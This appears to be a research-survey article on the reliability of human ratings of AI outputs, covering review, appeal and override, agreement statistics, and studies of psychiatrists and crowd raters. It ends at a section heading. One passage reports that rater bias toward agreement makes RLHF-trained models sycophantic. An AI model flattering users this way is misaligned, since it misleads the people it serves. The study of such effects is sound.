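# The reliability of human ratings of AI outputs, and how review, appeal and override affect them

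## Ratings, reliability and validity, and where review enters

Human ratings of AI outputs are judgements that people record about the text, images or actions that an AI system produces. A *rating* may be a score, a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a choice between two outputs. The *rater* is the person who first gives the rating, and may be a crowd worker, a contractor or an expert. Developers of large language models (programs that generate text after training on very large amounts of text) collect many ratings to train their models and to judge whether they are safe. Few ratings are final, because a colleague may check a rating, an affected party may dispute it, or a manager may set it aside. Any of these steps can make the record better or worse.

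### The forms of a rating and its two uses

A score places one item on a scale. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. A label assigns an output to a category. A pairwise choice compares two outputs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants indicated which answer they would rather receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". One task can combine several forms. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters read two candidate actions by an AI agent, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, chose the one they preferred overall, and wrote down why.

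The form of a rating affects whether a reviewer can check it later. A reviewer can test the label "leaks sensitive information" against the output and a written rule. A reviewer who disagrees with a bare preference has no such test and may only be reporting a different taste.

The first use of ratings is training. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Raters rank outputs by some criterion. If several raters judged the same output, developers combine their rankings, for example by majority. Developers then build a *reward model*, which is trained on these ratings to predict which outputs people prefer and can score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce more outputs that the reward model scores highly. A judgement that takes one rater a few seconds therefore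 influences many outputs that no person will rate. A related method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices.

The second use is measurement. A safety team runs a model on a set of test prompts, raters label the responses, and managers or regulators can act on the share labelled unsafe. Teams also use human ratings to decide which automated judges to trust. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, compares AI judges with a reference set of human labels, and its automated score includes only the judges that match closely enough.

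### The path of one rating

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how contractors rate ChatGPT's responses. The rater reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of responses. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of the same reporting, the rater scores each of four responses from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). The rater does not see the username but sometimes sees a summary of the user's earlier requests, which may include where the person lives. The instructions tell raters to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. In such operations, raters can normally change their scores until they submit them.

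The next step is *review*, in which a second person routinely checks the rating and may correct it. The reviewer normally sees the output, the first rating and any reasons the rater gave. Cox (2026) found in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that reviewers on OpenAI projects are contractors too. Part of their job is to catch raters who let an AI system do the work, and one sign they look for is very fast completion. A document Cox quotes forbids reviewers to use AI or AI detectors themselves. It also forbids them to tell raters why they suspect AI use, because raters could then hide it better. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes it hard for honest raters to defend themselves when they are suspected.

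Seeing the first rating can cause *anchoring*, in which a reviewer's judgement is pulled towards the value they saw first. The interface in *Project Kaleidoscope* shows reviewers a candidate label from an AI judge, but requires them to pick a label from the rubric instead of clicking "approve". This makes it harder to accept the suggestion reflexively, though the reviewer has still seen it. A stricter alternative is *blind re-rating*, in which the second person sees neither the first rating nor who contested it.

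Review can also remove raters. *PrivacyAlign* used an AI model to flag weak explanations, manually reviewed the raters with many flags, and deleted all annotations from those it confirmed as poor, including any sound ones.

*Adjudication* is the step in which a designated person or panel settles a disagreement between raters. In *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, two experts annotated each item independently, and a senior annotator then compared both versions and produced a single one through structured discussion. The team rightly measured agreement before this step, because only one version remained afterwards. Some projects discard disputed items instead. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several media, dropped 15% of its samples because raters could not reach consensus. The remaining ratings in such projects show more agreement than the raters'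 original judgements did.

An *appeal* is a request to reconsider a rating, made by someone the rating affects, such as a rater who lost work over a reviewer's finding or a development team whose model was labelled "unsafe". The person who hears the appeal can usually change the rating, and sees the complaint along with the original file, so they know who is unhappy and what outcome that person wants. There is little direct evidence on appeals in AI rating, and most of what researchers know about the effects of appeals comes from other institutions. A team has a strong incentive to contest an "unsafe" label but none to contest an undeserved "safe" one, so appeals tend to produce *one-sided re-checking*, in which people look again only at ratings of one kind, usually the unfavourable ones.

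The *override* comes last, when someone with authority replaces a rating or decides against it. A manager weighing a release may see only a summary figure and the cost of delay, not the responses that were rated. The manager can also change the result without changing any individual rating, by dropping a rater or altering how the team combines the ratings.

Coyne argues that whether an override is legitimate depends on what the raters are there to do. If they apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the designers have no reason to keep a rating they think is mistaken. If raters supply evidence, about facts or about what a community finds offensive, it is irrational to ignore them merely because one disagrees. Raters might also have authority of their own, so that designers should comply even when they disagree. Coyne thinks a lone rater never has this authority,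 which requires a random or representative group and an organisation that has consented to be bound. Raters who follow the guide quoted in Cox's Project Lily report, which sets out what an excellent response should do, fit the first role best. A safety label looks more like evidence, so a manager who overrides one needs a reason beyond disagreement.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent ratings are when another rater, or the same rater later, judges the same output. *Validity* is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure, such as correctness or harmfulness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are consistent but wrong, so reliability does not guarantee validity. Validity still requires some reliability, because readings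 that varied at random would not be accurate either.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to store home-made garlic oil, and the response recommends a sealed jar in the cupboard for a month, explaining that the oil keeps the air out. The bacterium that causes botulism grows where there is no air, so garlic under oil at room temperature can become poisonous. Five raters who don't know this label the response safe, because the advice is clear and polite and the explanation sounds right. The raters agree completely on a label that is wrong. A sixth rater from the same pool would probably choose the same label, and so would a reviewer with the same gap in knowledge.

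Raters can also be consistent while judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may give the same answer every time, so a repeat test would not reveal that they are using different definitions. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that developers should establish whether a rater's response reflects a real preference before deciding how to combine it with others. One person in their data scored an identical exchange ("Hello", followed by a stock greeting from the chatbot) 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which seems unlikely to reflect a real preference.

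Disagreement between raters is not always a fault. Coyne notes that if raters stand in for a divided public, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and a high agreement score is the wrong test of their work. The test makes sense for the garlic oil example because there is a correct answer.

### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of outputs on which two raters agree. It misleads when one label is much more common than the other, as "safe" usually is. Suppose two raters label 100 responses:

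| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each says "safe" 90% of the time, and two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both say "safe" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "unsafe" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. *Kappa* corrects for this. With observed agreement p_o and chance agreement p_e,

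kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two raters' agreement was 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18. The responses that matter for a safety evaluation are the 15 in the table that at least one rater called unsafe, and the raters agreed on only 5 of those.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use remembered preferences, includes one set of human judgements with 97.75% agreement where 97.77% was expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.010. Another question in the same study had 99.25% agreement and a kappa of 0.985. The raw percentages are close, but only the second result is evidence that the raters could tell the cases apart. When every rater gives every item the same label, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so kappa is undefined.

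Kappa in this form compares two raters who have both judged every item. Large operations rarely work that way, since hundreds of people each see a small part of the material. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters, and it tolerates missing ratings. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. In the example above D_o is 0.10 and D_e about 0.18, so alpha comes to about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. An alpha below 0 means systematic disagreement. The analyst also chooses how to count distance between ratings, so that on a five-point scale a 1 against a 5 can weigh more than a 1 against a 2. Plain kappa treats the two alike.

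For numerical scores the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the rated outputs and not from raters or error:

ICC = V_outputs / (V_outputs + V_raters + V_error).

If the outputs contribute a variance of 1.5, the raters 0.5 and leftover error 1.0, the ICC is 0.5. Rater variance comes partly from differences in *leniency*, a tendency to rate more favourably than the output deserves. When some raters are lenient and others are not, an output's score depends on who rated it. Stanford AIMS Lab observes that a rater who simply uses the high end of the scale distorts the level of scores but not necessarily the ranking, which may be all that a training team wants. The distorted level is a serious problem for a safety team with a fixed pass mark. If all the raters are equally lenient, the rater variance is zero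 and the ICC can be high even though the scores are too high.

The ICC also depends on the material. If the same raters score outputs that are more alike, so that V_outputs falls to 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.25 even though the raters' judgment is no worse. Comparisons of reliability across projects therefore need care. Kappa similarly depends on how common each label is.

### Random error and error that raters share

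What does an unreliable rating do to a model trained on it? Take two responses, A and B, and let p be the true probability that a rater prefers A. Suppose that raters misread or misclick at random and so record the opposite of their preference in a fraction e of cases. "A" then enters the data in two ways: a rater prefers A and records it correctly, with probability p(1 − e), or prefers B and slips, with probability (1 − p)e. Together,

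observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e.

With p = 0.80 and e = 0.2, this gives 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove the same relation for direct preference optimisation. When preferences are flipped at random, the best-fitting model reproduces the diluted probability instead of the true one. In a reward model, the flips shrink the gap between the two responses' rewards. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets this gap equal to the log odds of preferring A, so it falls from about 1.39 to 0.75.

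A still comes out ahead of B. As long as e is below one half, random flips move every preference closer to 50:50 but never reverse it. Anyone who knows e can also recover the original preference by calculating (0.68 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.80.

Repeat ratings offer a rough way to estimate e. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each recorded choice independently flips a fixed preference with probability e, two choices match with probability (1 − e)² + e², and a match rate of 68% implies e = 0.2. The sample is tiny, but it also casts doubt on the assumption that every choice has the same chance of a flip, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) calls the standard random noise model. Participants chose the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", but only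 58.6% of the time when they had said "slightly better". The same calculation gives an e of about 0.15 for the first set of comparisons and 0.29 for the second, so errors are more common in close calls.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation of random error in which 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels differed from their noise-free versions. The predicted relation between data and performance still held, though less tightly, and the authors suspect that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. Liang and colleagues are more concerned about noise, citing work in which a 10% increase in the noise rate could cut a model's win rate by 30%. In a safety measurement, random error can also make a model look less safe than it is. If 2% of a model's responses are truly unsafe and raters mislabel 5% at random in either direction, the same formula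 gives a measured rate of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 6.8%. Rating more responses makes this figure more precise but does not correct it. An estimate of the error rate e would help, as would several independent ratings of each response, since independent errors rarely coincide.

Shared error differs from random error because it can reverse which answer raters favor. Suppose well-informed judges would choose a short, accurate answer over a long, padded one 60% of the time, but every rater in the pool has the same bias toward length, which lowers the short answer's share by 15 points to 45%. With 100 ratings, the standard error on that figure is about 5 points. With 10,000, it is half a point, and the developer can be confident that people prefer the padded answer. Random flips at e = 0.2 would have lowered the 60% to 56%, leaving the short answer ahead. The shared bias changes the value the ratings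 converge on, so collecting more ratings or adding raters from the same pool won't correct it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a case in which stressful working conditions shift raters' preferences. If 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises their preference for one kind of response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises from 0.50 to 0.53. This shift is the same whether raters' errors are independent or clustered, but clustering also makes the estimate less precise. In their example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the ratings carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The values are illustrative, and the paper presents the mechanism as a hypothesis not yet tested on real preference data.

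There is better evidence that raters share some biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that raters favor answers that match a user's beliefs. Training can then amplify these biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a bias toward agreement in raters' choices enters the learned reward and makes the trained model more likely to agree with users. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that a reward model may turn a weak pattern in human choices into a strong preference.

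The two kinds of error are not always easy to separate in practice. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on the 100-point scale than the more consistent half did, and that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The formula above assumes symmetrical noise, so it does not describe inconsistency that leans towards "harmless". Some of the link may come from the scale's upper limit, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also does not establish which group was right about the harm.

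Settling that requires a standard from outside the pool of raters. A common one is the *gold item*, an output that already has a reference rating, which the operation mixes in with the others to test raters. A gold item about garlic in oil would reveal the mistake all five raters made in the earlier case, provided that whoever set the reference rating knew about botulism.

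## Studies of how often raters of AI outputs agree

A gold item compares a rater with a settled answer, but most studies of AI outputs have no such answer, so they compare raters with one another. Agreement has long been poor. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of how researchers test text-writing systems, found that agreement was usually below the acceptable range on most scales for such statistics. Recent studies use better models and sometimes better-qualified raters, but their agreement figures are not clearly higher.

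### Published figures

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured agreement on ordinary chatbot conversations. They drew 100 exchanges from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the replies. Of the 106 people they recruited online, 94 passed an attention check. Half of the recruits read two replies to each prompt, and half heard a synthetic voice speak them. About nine people scored each reply, using an unnumbered slider from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect). The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio, so roughly three-quarters of the variation in the text scores came from raters and error rather than from the replies. The researchers had screened out offensive and distressing material, so controversy does not explain the result.

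Experts do not reliably agree with each other more than other raters do. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate AI responses to mental-health prompts and found an intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.30 on every factor. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, cite an older case, the SummEval benchmark of machine-written news summaries, in which experts at first agreed less than crowd workers did. The highest raw agreement percentages come from *Frankentext* (2025), where three raters judged each of 30 AI-written stories, but the range it reports also includes the raters' agreement with an AI judge.

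| Task | Raters | Agreement | Year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | 5 crowd workers per summary | kappa 0.492 | 2021 (history) | Haldar and Hockenmaier |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts per summary | kappa 0.413, then 0.713 in a second round | 2021 (history) | Haldar and Hockenmaier |
| Helpful and harmless chatbot replies (Anthropic) | Pairs of raters | 63% raw agreement | 2022 (history) | Broukhim and colleagues |
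| AI-written stories | 3 per story | 67% to 97% raw agreement | 2025 | *Frankentext* |
| Everyday chatbot replies, read | About 9 per reply | ICC 0.241, alpha 0.228 | 2026 | Broukhim and colleagues |
| Everyday chatbot replies, heard | About 9 per reply | ICC 0.312, alpha 0.315 | 2026 | Broukhim and colleagues |
| Mental-health responses | 3 psychiatrists | ICC 0.087 to 0.295, alpha −0.203 to 0.209 | 2026 | Jafari and colleagues |

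These figures can't be ranked directly. The 63% is raw agreement on a choice between two replies. If each reply is equally likely to win, chance alone gives 50%, so kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, which is not much better than the figures from 2026. The 97% for the stories may reflect strong agreement or little more than chance, depending on how many stories received the same answer.

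A single set of ratings can produce very different agreement figures. For the text replies in the study by Broukhim and colleagues, alpha is 0.228 on the slider scores but 0.031 on the raw labels "A", "B" and "tie". The second figure is close to zero because the researchers varied which reply came first, so two people who preferred the same reply often recorded opposite letters. The ICC is 0.241 for one rater and 0.738 for the average of about nine, and a paper can accurately report either. The expert kappa of 0.713 for SummEval also needs careful interpretation, since it measures agreement after a further round of rating, not agreement among people rating the summaries for the first time.

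Agreement on scores also does not guarantee agreement on which reply is better, and RLHF usually trains on that choice. Broukhim and colleagues averaged the scores separately for people who read the replies and people who heard them. The two groups' averages favoured the same reply for 53 of the 100 prompts, which is no better than chance. The averages were fairly repeatable within each group, but some of that repeatability may come from prompts where everybody liked both replies, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

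### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues tested whether expert judgement gives AI developers a stable standard in a field where errors can be fatal. They wrote artificial user prompts at three levels each of clinical severity and directness. The prompts covered ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions, and punishing behaviour typical of ADHD. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts.

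The three raters were certified psychiatrists with different specialisms. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then scored all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them, rating eight factors from 1 to 5. The factors were severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, actionability and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response set out the limits of what an AI can offer. This produced 8,640 scores. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

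The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223 to 0.556, which is "fair" at best on the researchers' scale. With all factors pooled, the single-rater ICC was 0.269, close to the 0.241 for online recruits who read harmless small talk, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

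The ICC was probably low partly because the responses received similar scores. The psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.64 and 4.19 out of 5, so most responses scored in the upper part of the scale, and for most kinds of risk the average deviation between raters was about half a point. The same three psychiatrists would probably have reached a higher ICC on a set that included some plainly dangerous responses.

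The alpha for boundaries was −0.203. A constant gap between raters is enough to produce a negative alpha, though Jafari and colleagues take this value to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. Suppose one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2. Neither rater's scores vary, so they can't move in opposite directions. The two scores for any response always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool differ only about half the time. Observed disagreement is therefore twice the expected amount, and alpha is 1 − 2 = −1.

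Something similar happened with the boundaries factor. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5. Where A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, which is close to C's overall rate, so knowing A's score barely helps predict C's. Three other factors also had alphas below zero, the lowest −0.024, but their confidence intervals include zero, so they are not evidence of systematic disagreement.

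Raters disagreed widely about responses on suicide and self-harm. The mean absolute deviation was 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, against 0.461 for ADHD. The paper's abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, but its results give a slightly higher value, 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. It is worrying that agreement was worst where mistakes matter most, but the gap between suicide and ADHD, though statistically significant (p = 0.022), is only 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale. On boundaries, raters disagreed far more about GPT-5's responses than about Llama 3.2's, so an agreement figure from one model may not apply to another.

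In the interviews, the psychiatrists gave explanations consistent with their scores. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and generally passed it if it could not. Expert B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold response failed. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which hardly any did. On boundaries, Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

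They also described a problem unrelated to clinical outlook. A psychiatrist who rates a single reply cannot see the patient, and Expert B pointed out that each rater may be imagining a different one. Two experts with identical values could therefore disagree. Researchers could give raters a few lines about the user's age, history and support, and measure how much the disagreement falls.

The researchers' interpretation of Rater C's harm scores is doubtful because it requires a high score to mean more harm, yet they describe 5 as the best score on each factor. The overall averages they compare also make sense only if 5 is best. They argue that C saw the responses as both more harmful and less adequate than the other raters did, because C's harm scores were the highest (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood). If 5 is the best score, C found the responses nearly harmless but poor as care.

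Three raters are enough to show that training, a shared rubric and a calibration session do not guarantee agreement, because that takes only one counterexample. Jafari and colleagues claim no more than this when they call the result an existence proof. Three raters cannot show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. Nor can they separate an outlook from the person who holds it, since each outlook had only one representative. C may be strict because of a cultural orientation or may just be a strict marker. The confidence interval around the pooled ICC (0.245 to 0.293) is narrow because there were many responses, but another three raters might produce a different ICC. The interviews took place after the ratings, when people tend to find tidy reasons for what they have done. A stronger study would recruit several psychiatrists of each orientation, ask them to declare it beforehand, and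 have them rate some responses twice. This study had no repeat ratings, so it is unknown how often each rater would have disagreed with their own earlier scores.

### Filtering raters in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether raters agreed with themselves, using two datasets collected by other teams. In PRISM, some users had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Nobody in PluriHarms saw a prompt twice, so the team compared each rater's scores for prompts with similar meanings. In both datasets, they counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale. By this standard, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was 54.9%. The two PRISM figures are so far apart that neither is a safe estimate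 of how often people contradict themselves.

The team then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had given identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference, such as an exchange of greetings. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The team chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions describe the kinds of inconsistency and not how common it is.

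The clearest test of rater consistency in PluriHarms used three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. There were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but it is hard to see what values would justify that 100-point gap.

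The filtering result rests on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores.

Each theme had to have at least five prompts. A ratio well below 1 means a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. If the ratio is near 1, the theme does not help predict the score. Dividing by the rater's own variance is meant to adjust for raters who use only a small part of the scale.

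This measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts, which may not be inconsistency. Suppose there are ten prompts, five on self-harm and five on privacy, and each theme runs from a mild question to a dangerous request. A rater who judges by topic, giving 90 to every self-harm prompt and 40 to every privacy prompt, has a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. Another rater judges by seriousness and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within each theme, always the same score for the same degree of danger. That rater's ratio is about 1.1, which counts as worse than random. Most people would prefer the second rater for a safety evaluation, but the filter would remove that rater first.

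The 13-point difference in harm scores is the gap between the two halves of the raters when they are split at the median ratio. The paper describes it as a shift that filtering causes, but discarding one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The effect on majority labels comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority verdict, with a score of 50 dividing harmless from harmful. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half were drawn from, and for 11 when only the less consistent half were. The headline figure, that filtering flips 18.6% of labels, may be the sum of both counts. If so, removing the less consistent raters flips about 11% of labels, and the rest of the figure comes from removing the more consistent ones. The simulation also lacked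 a comparison with a random half of the raters, which would have shown how many close verdicts change regardless of which raters are removed.

The filter surely removes some noise, including raters like the one who scored the reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted a rater's ratio, so filtering is unlikely to exclude a particular social group. But the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with how harmful a rater found the prompts overall, so a filter that removes raters with high ratios removes lenient raters, some of whom may be lenient for good reasons. In the team's statistical model, themes also account for more of the variation in the ratio (0.036) than raters do (0.008). If a theme is hard to judge consistently, it is more sensible to rewrite the question or collect more ratings on it than to dismiss raters.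 A filter based on exact repeats would be much easier to defend. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering by their measures produces a better reward model.

### Error or a real difference of values

If most disagreement between raters is error, a developer should average their ratings or train them until they disagree less. If it reflects real differences in values, averaging hides a choice that somebody ought to make openly. The cause of disagreement also affects what review and appeal can achieve, because a reviewer can correct a rater's mistake but can only override a rater who holds different values.

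The best argument that disagreement is mostly error starts from people's disagreement with themselves. When someone gives the same greeting 10 and then 100, no difference of values between people is involved. Such slips also make people look more divided than they are. The repeat ratings in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied that each recorded choice was wrong about 20% of the time. Two raters with identical preferences and that rate of independent error would match only 68% of the time. If they truly disagreed, their recorded choices would still match in the 32% of cases where exactly one of them slipped. Anthropic's 63% raw agreement could then arise from raters whose real preferences coincide in a share q of comparisons, where

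0.68q + 0.32(1 − q) = 0.63, so q ≈ 0.86.

Under these assumptions, raters who look barely better than chance agree on about six comparisons in seven. The error rate comes from ten people doing a different task, so the calculation only illustrates the size of the effect. The SummEval expert ratings also suggest that error is a source of disagreement, since the experts' kappa rose from 0.413 to 0.713 in the second round and their values are unlikely to have changed much in between.

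The best argument that disagreements between raters reflect real differences is that they often follow a pattern that random error would not produce. Rater A scored above Rater C in 52% of comparisons and below in only 15%, whereas random errors would split evenly. The gap between them was 1.69 points on boundaries, 1.24 on empathy and between 0.41 and 0.73 on the other factors. If C were just a harsher marker, the gap would be about the same on every factor, and subtracting a constant from A's scores would remove it. C also stated the rule behind the boundaries scores, and the scores fit it. Jafari and colleagues also cite DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, in which demographic factors predicted the substantial disagreement among raters, which careless rating would not explain.

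They conclude that adjudication cannot settle such disputes. There may be no correct answer to find. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Longer discussion might only make the experts conform, and to agree, one of them would have to give up a clinical philosophy.

This conclusion is too strong for the paper's own clearest case. The dispute over boundaries combines a policy question, whether a mental-health chatbot should have to say explicitly that it is not a professional, with the question of whether a given response says so. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings is a poor way to settle the policy question. Expert A's 3.8 and Expert C's 2.1 average to about 3, a score that reflects neither expert's view. All three could answer the second question almost identically if the rubric told them what to look for. If an organisation decided the policy first and then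 asked its raters to apply it, a reviewer could check much of what the raters now disagree about. The organisation would still have to defend the policy, and Expert C might still think it wrong.

Some disagreements have several causes at once. Raters scoring empathy, for example, may disagree about what it is, how much it matters and whether a given reply shows it. Raters may also share the same values but interpret the question differently, which fits neither side of the dispute. Repeat ratings don't reveal this, but interviews can, as they did with Expert C.

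To separate error from lasting differences between raters, a study needs several raters for each output and repeat ratings from each of them. If raters disagreed with each other more than with their own earlier ratings, the excess would reflect stable differences in values, interpretation or strictness. Neither of the two main studies has both kinds of data. PRISM has repeat ratings but no overlap between raters, because users scored only their own conversations. The psychiatrists all rated the same outputs, but never rated any of them twice. The evidence so far suggests that error causes most of the disagreement in trivial or hurried judgements, and that lasting differences matter more when experts apply a vague standard to a serious case. No one yet knows how much of each a typical preference dataset contains.

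### What studies leave out

Many studies do not report how far raters agreed. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer pieces of AI-written text. Only 46% reported agreement. Some of the others could not because they had a single rater, but the share was still only 51% among papers with more than one. The typical paper that gave a number used three raters.

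Papers have probably become more likely to report how often raters agree. *Evaluation of Text Generation* cites a 2019 count in which 18% of 135 papers included an agreement analysis. *LongEval* (2023) found agreement figures in 12 of 44 papers on summarising long texts, or 12 of the 33 that used several raters per summary. The counts cover different kinds of paper, so they do not measure a trend precisely. *LongEval* also found that only 2 of the 44 papers had released their raw human ratings, so readers cannot calculate missing agreement figures for the others.

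About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read explain how the researchers resolved disagreements. Majority vote was the most common method (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and some form of consensus (17%). Readers of the other papers cannot know whether a label was unanimous, decided by two votes to one, or reached through discussion. Some teams, like the one behind *Omni-Reward*, kept only samples on which raters agreed. Mei and colleagues gave papers credit for any information, however little, so reporting is probably worse than their figures suggest. They also note that an agreement figure may be unnecessary when raters settle everything by discussion, though this is fair only if nobody needs to know how hard the cases were.

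Their own paper shows how easily these figures can be misreported. Its account of the method gives 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for yes-or-no questions about the papers, but the template paragraph it offers other researchers gives 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same exercise.

Health care has a similar gap. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), a review in a medical informatics journal, covered 71 studies in which people judged AI answers to health questions. The review uses "reliability" to mean how far the AI's answers can be trusted. The list of items extracted from each study did not include an agreement statistic, so the review does not show how many studies omitted one. The studies often had too few raters to allow much measurement of agreement. At least 22 used only one or two raters, and 47 used five or fewer. The limitation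 the studies reported most often was their raters' subjectivity.

Yang and colleagues also found that studies used the same word for different criteria. Depending on the study, "usefulness" meant relevance, completeness or clarity, and five studies did not define their criteria. Two panels might both agree strongly that an answer is "useful" and still have measured different qualities. Some studies asked clinicians to judge how well patients would understand an answer, but high agreement among clinicians would not show that patients understand it.

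Even fewer studies measure how often a rater agrees with himself. Haldar and Hockenmaier write that such data are completely missing from the human ratings in existing benchmarks, although researchers in essay marking, physiotherapy and clinical diagnosis routinely report them. AI judges increasingly replace human raters, and Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three of these judges three times each on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The most consistent one gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. MT-Bench can't show whether people are more consistent, because no one asked its human raters to judge the same conversations twice.

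Cost is a weak reason not to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, or $250, to the $5,000 budget.

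## Experiments on what leads raters to wrong judgements

Agreement figures cannot show whether raters are right. Experimenters can test this by using outputs whose correct rating they know, or by changing a feature that should not matter, such as tone, and checking whether the ratings change. The experiments in this section all use text written by AI systems, and in most of them the raters err in the same direction.

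### Assertive wording

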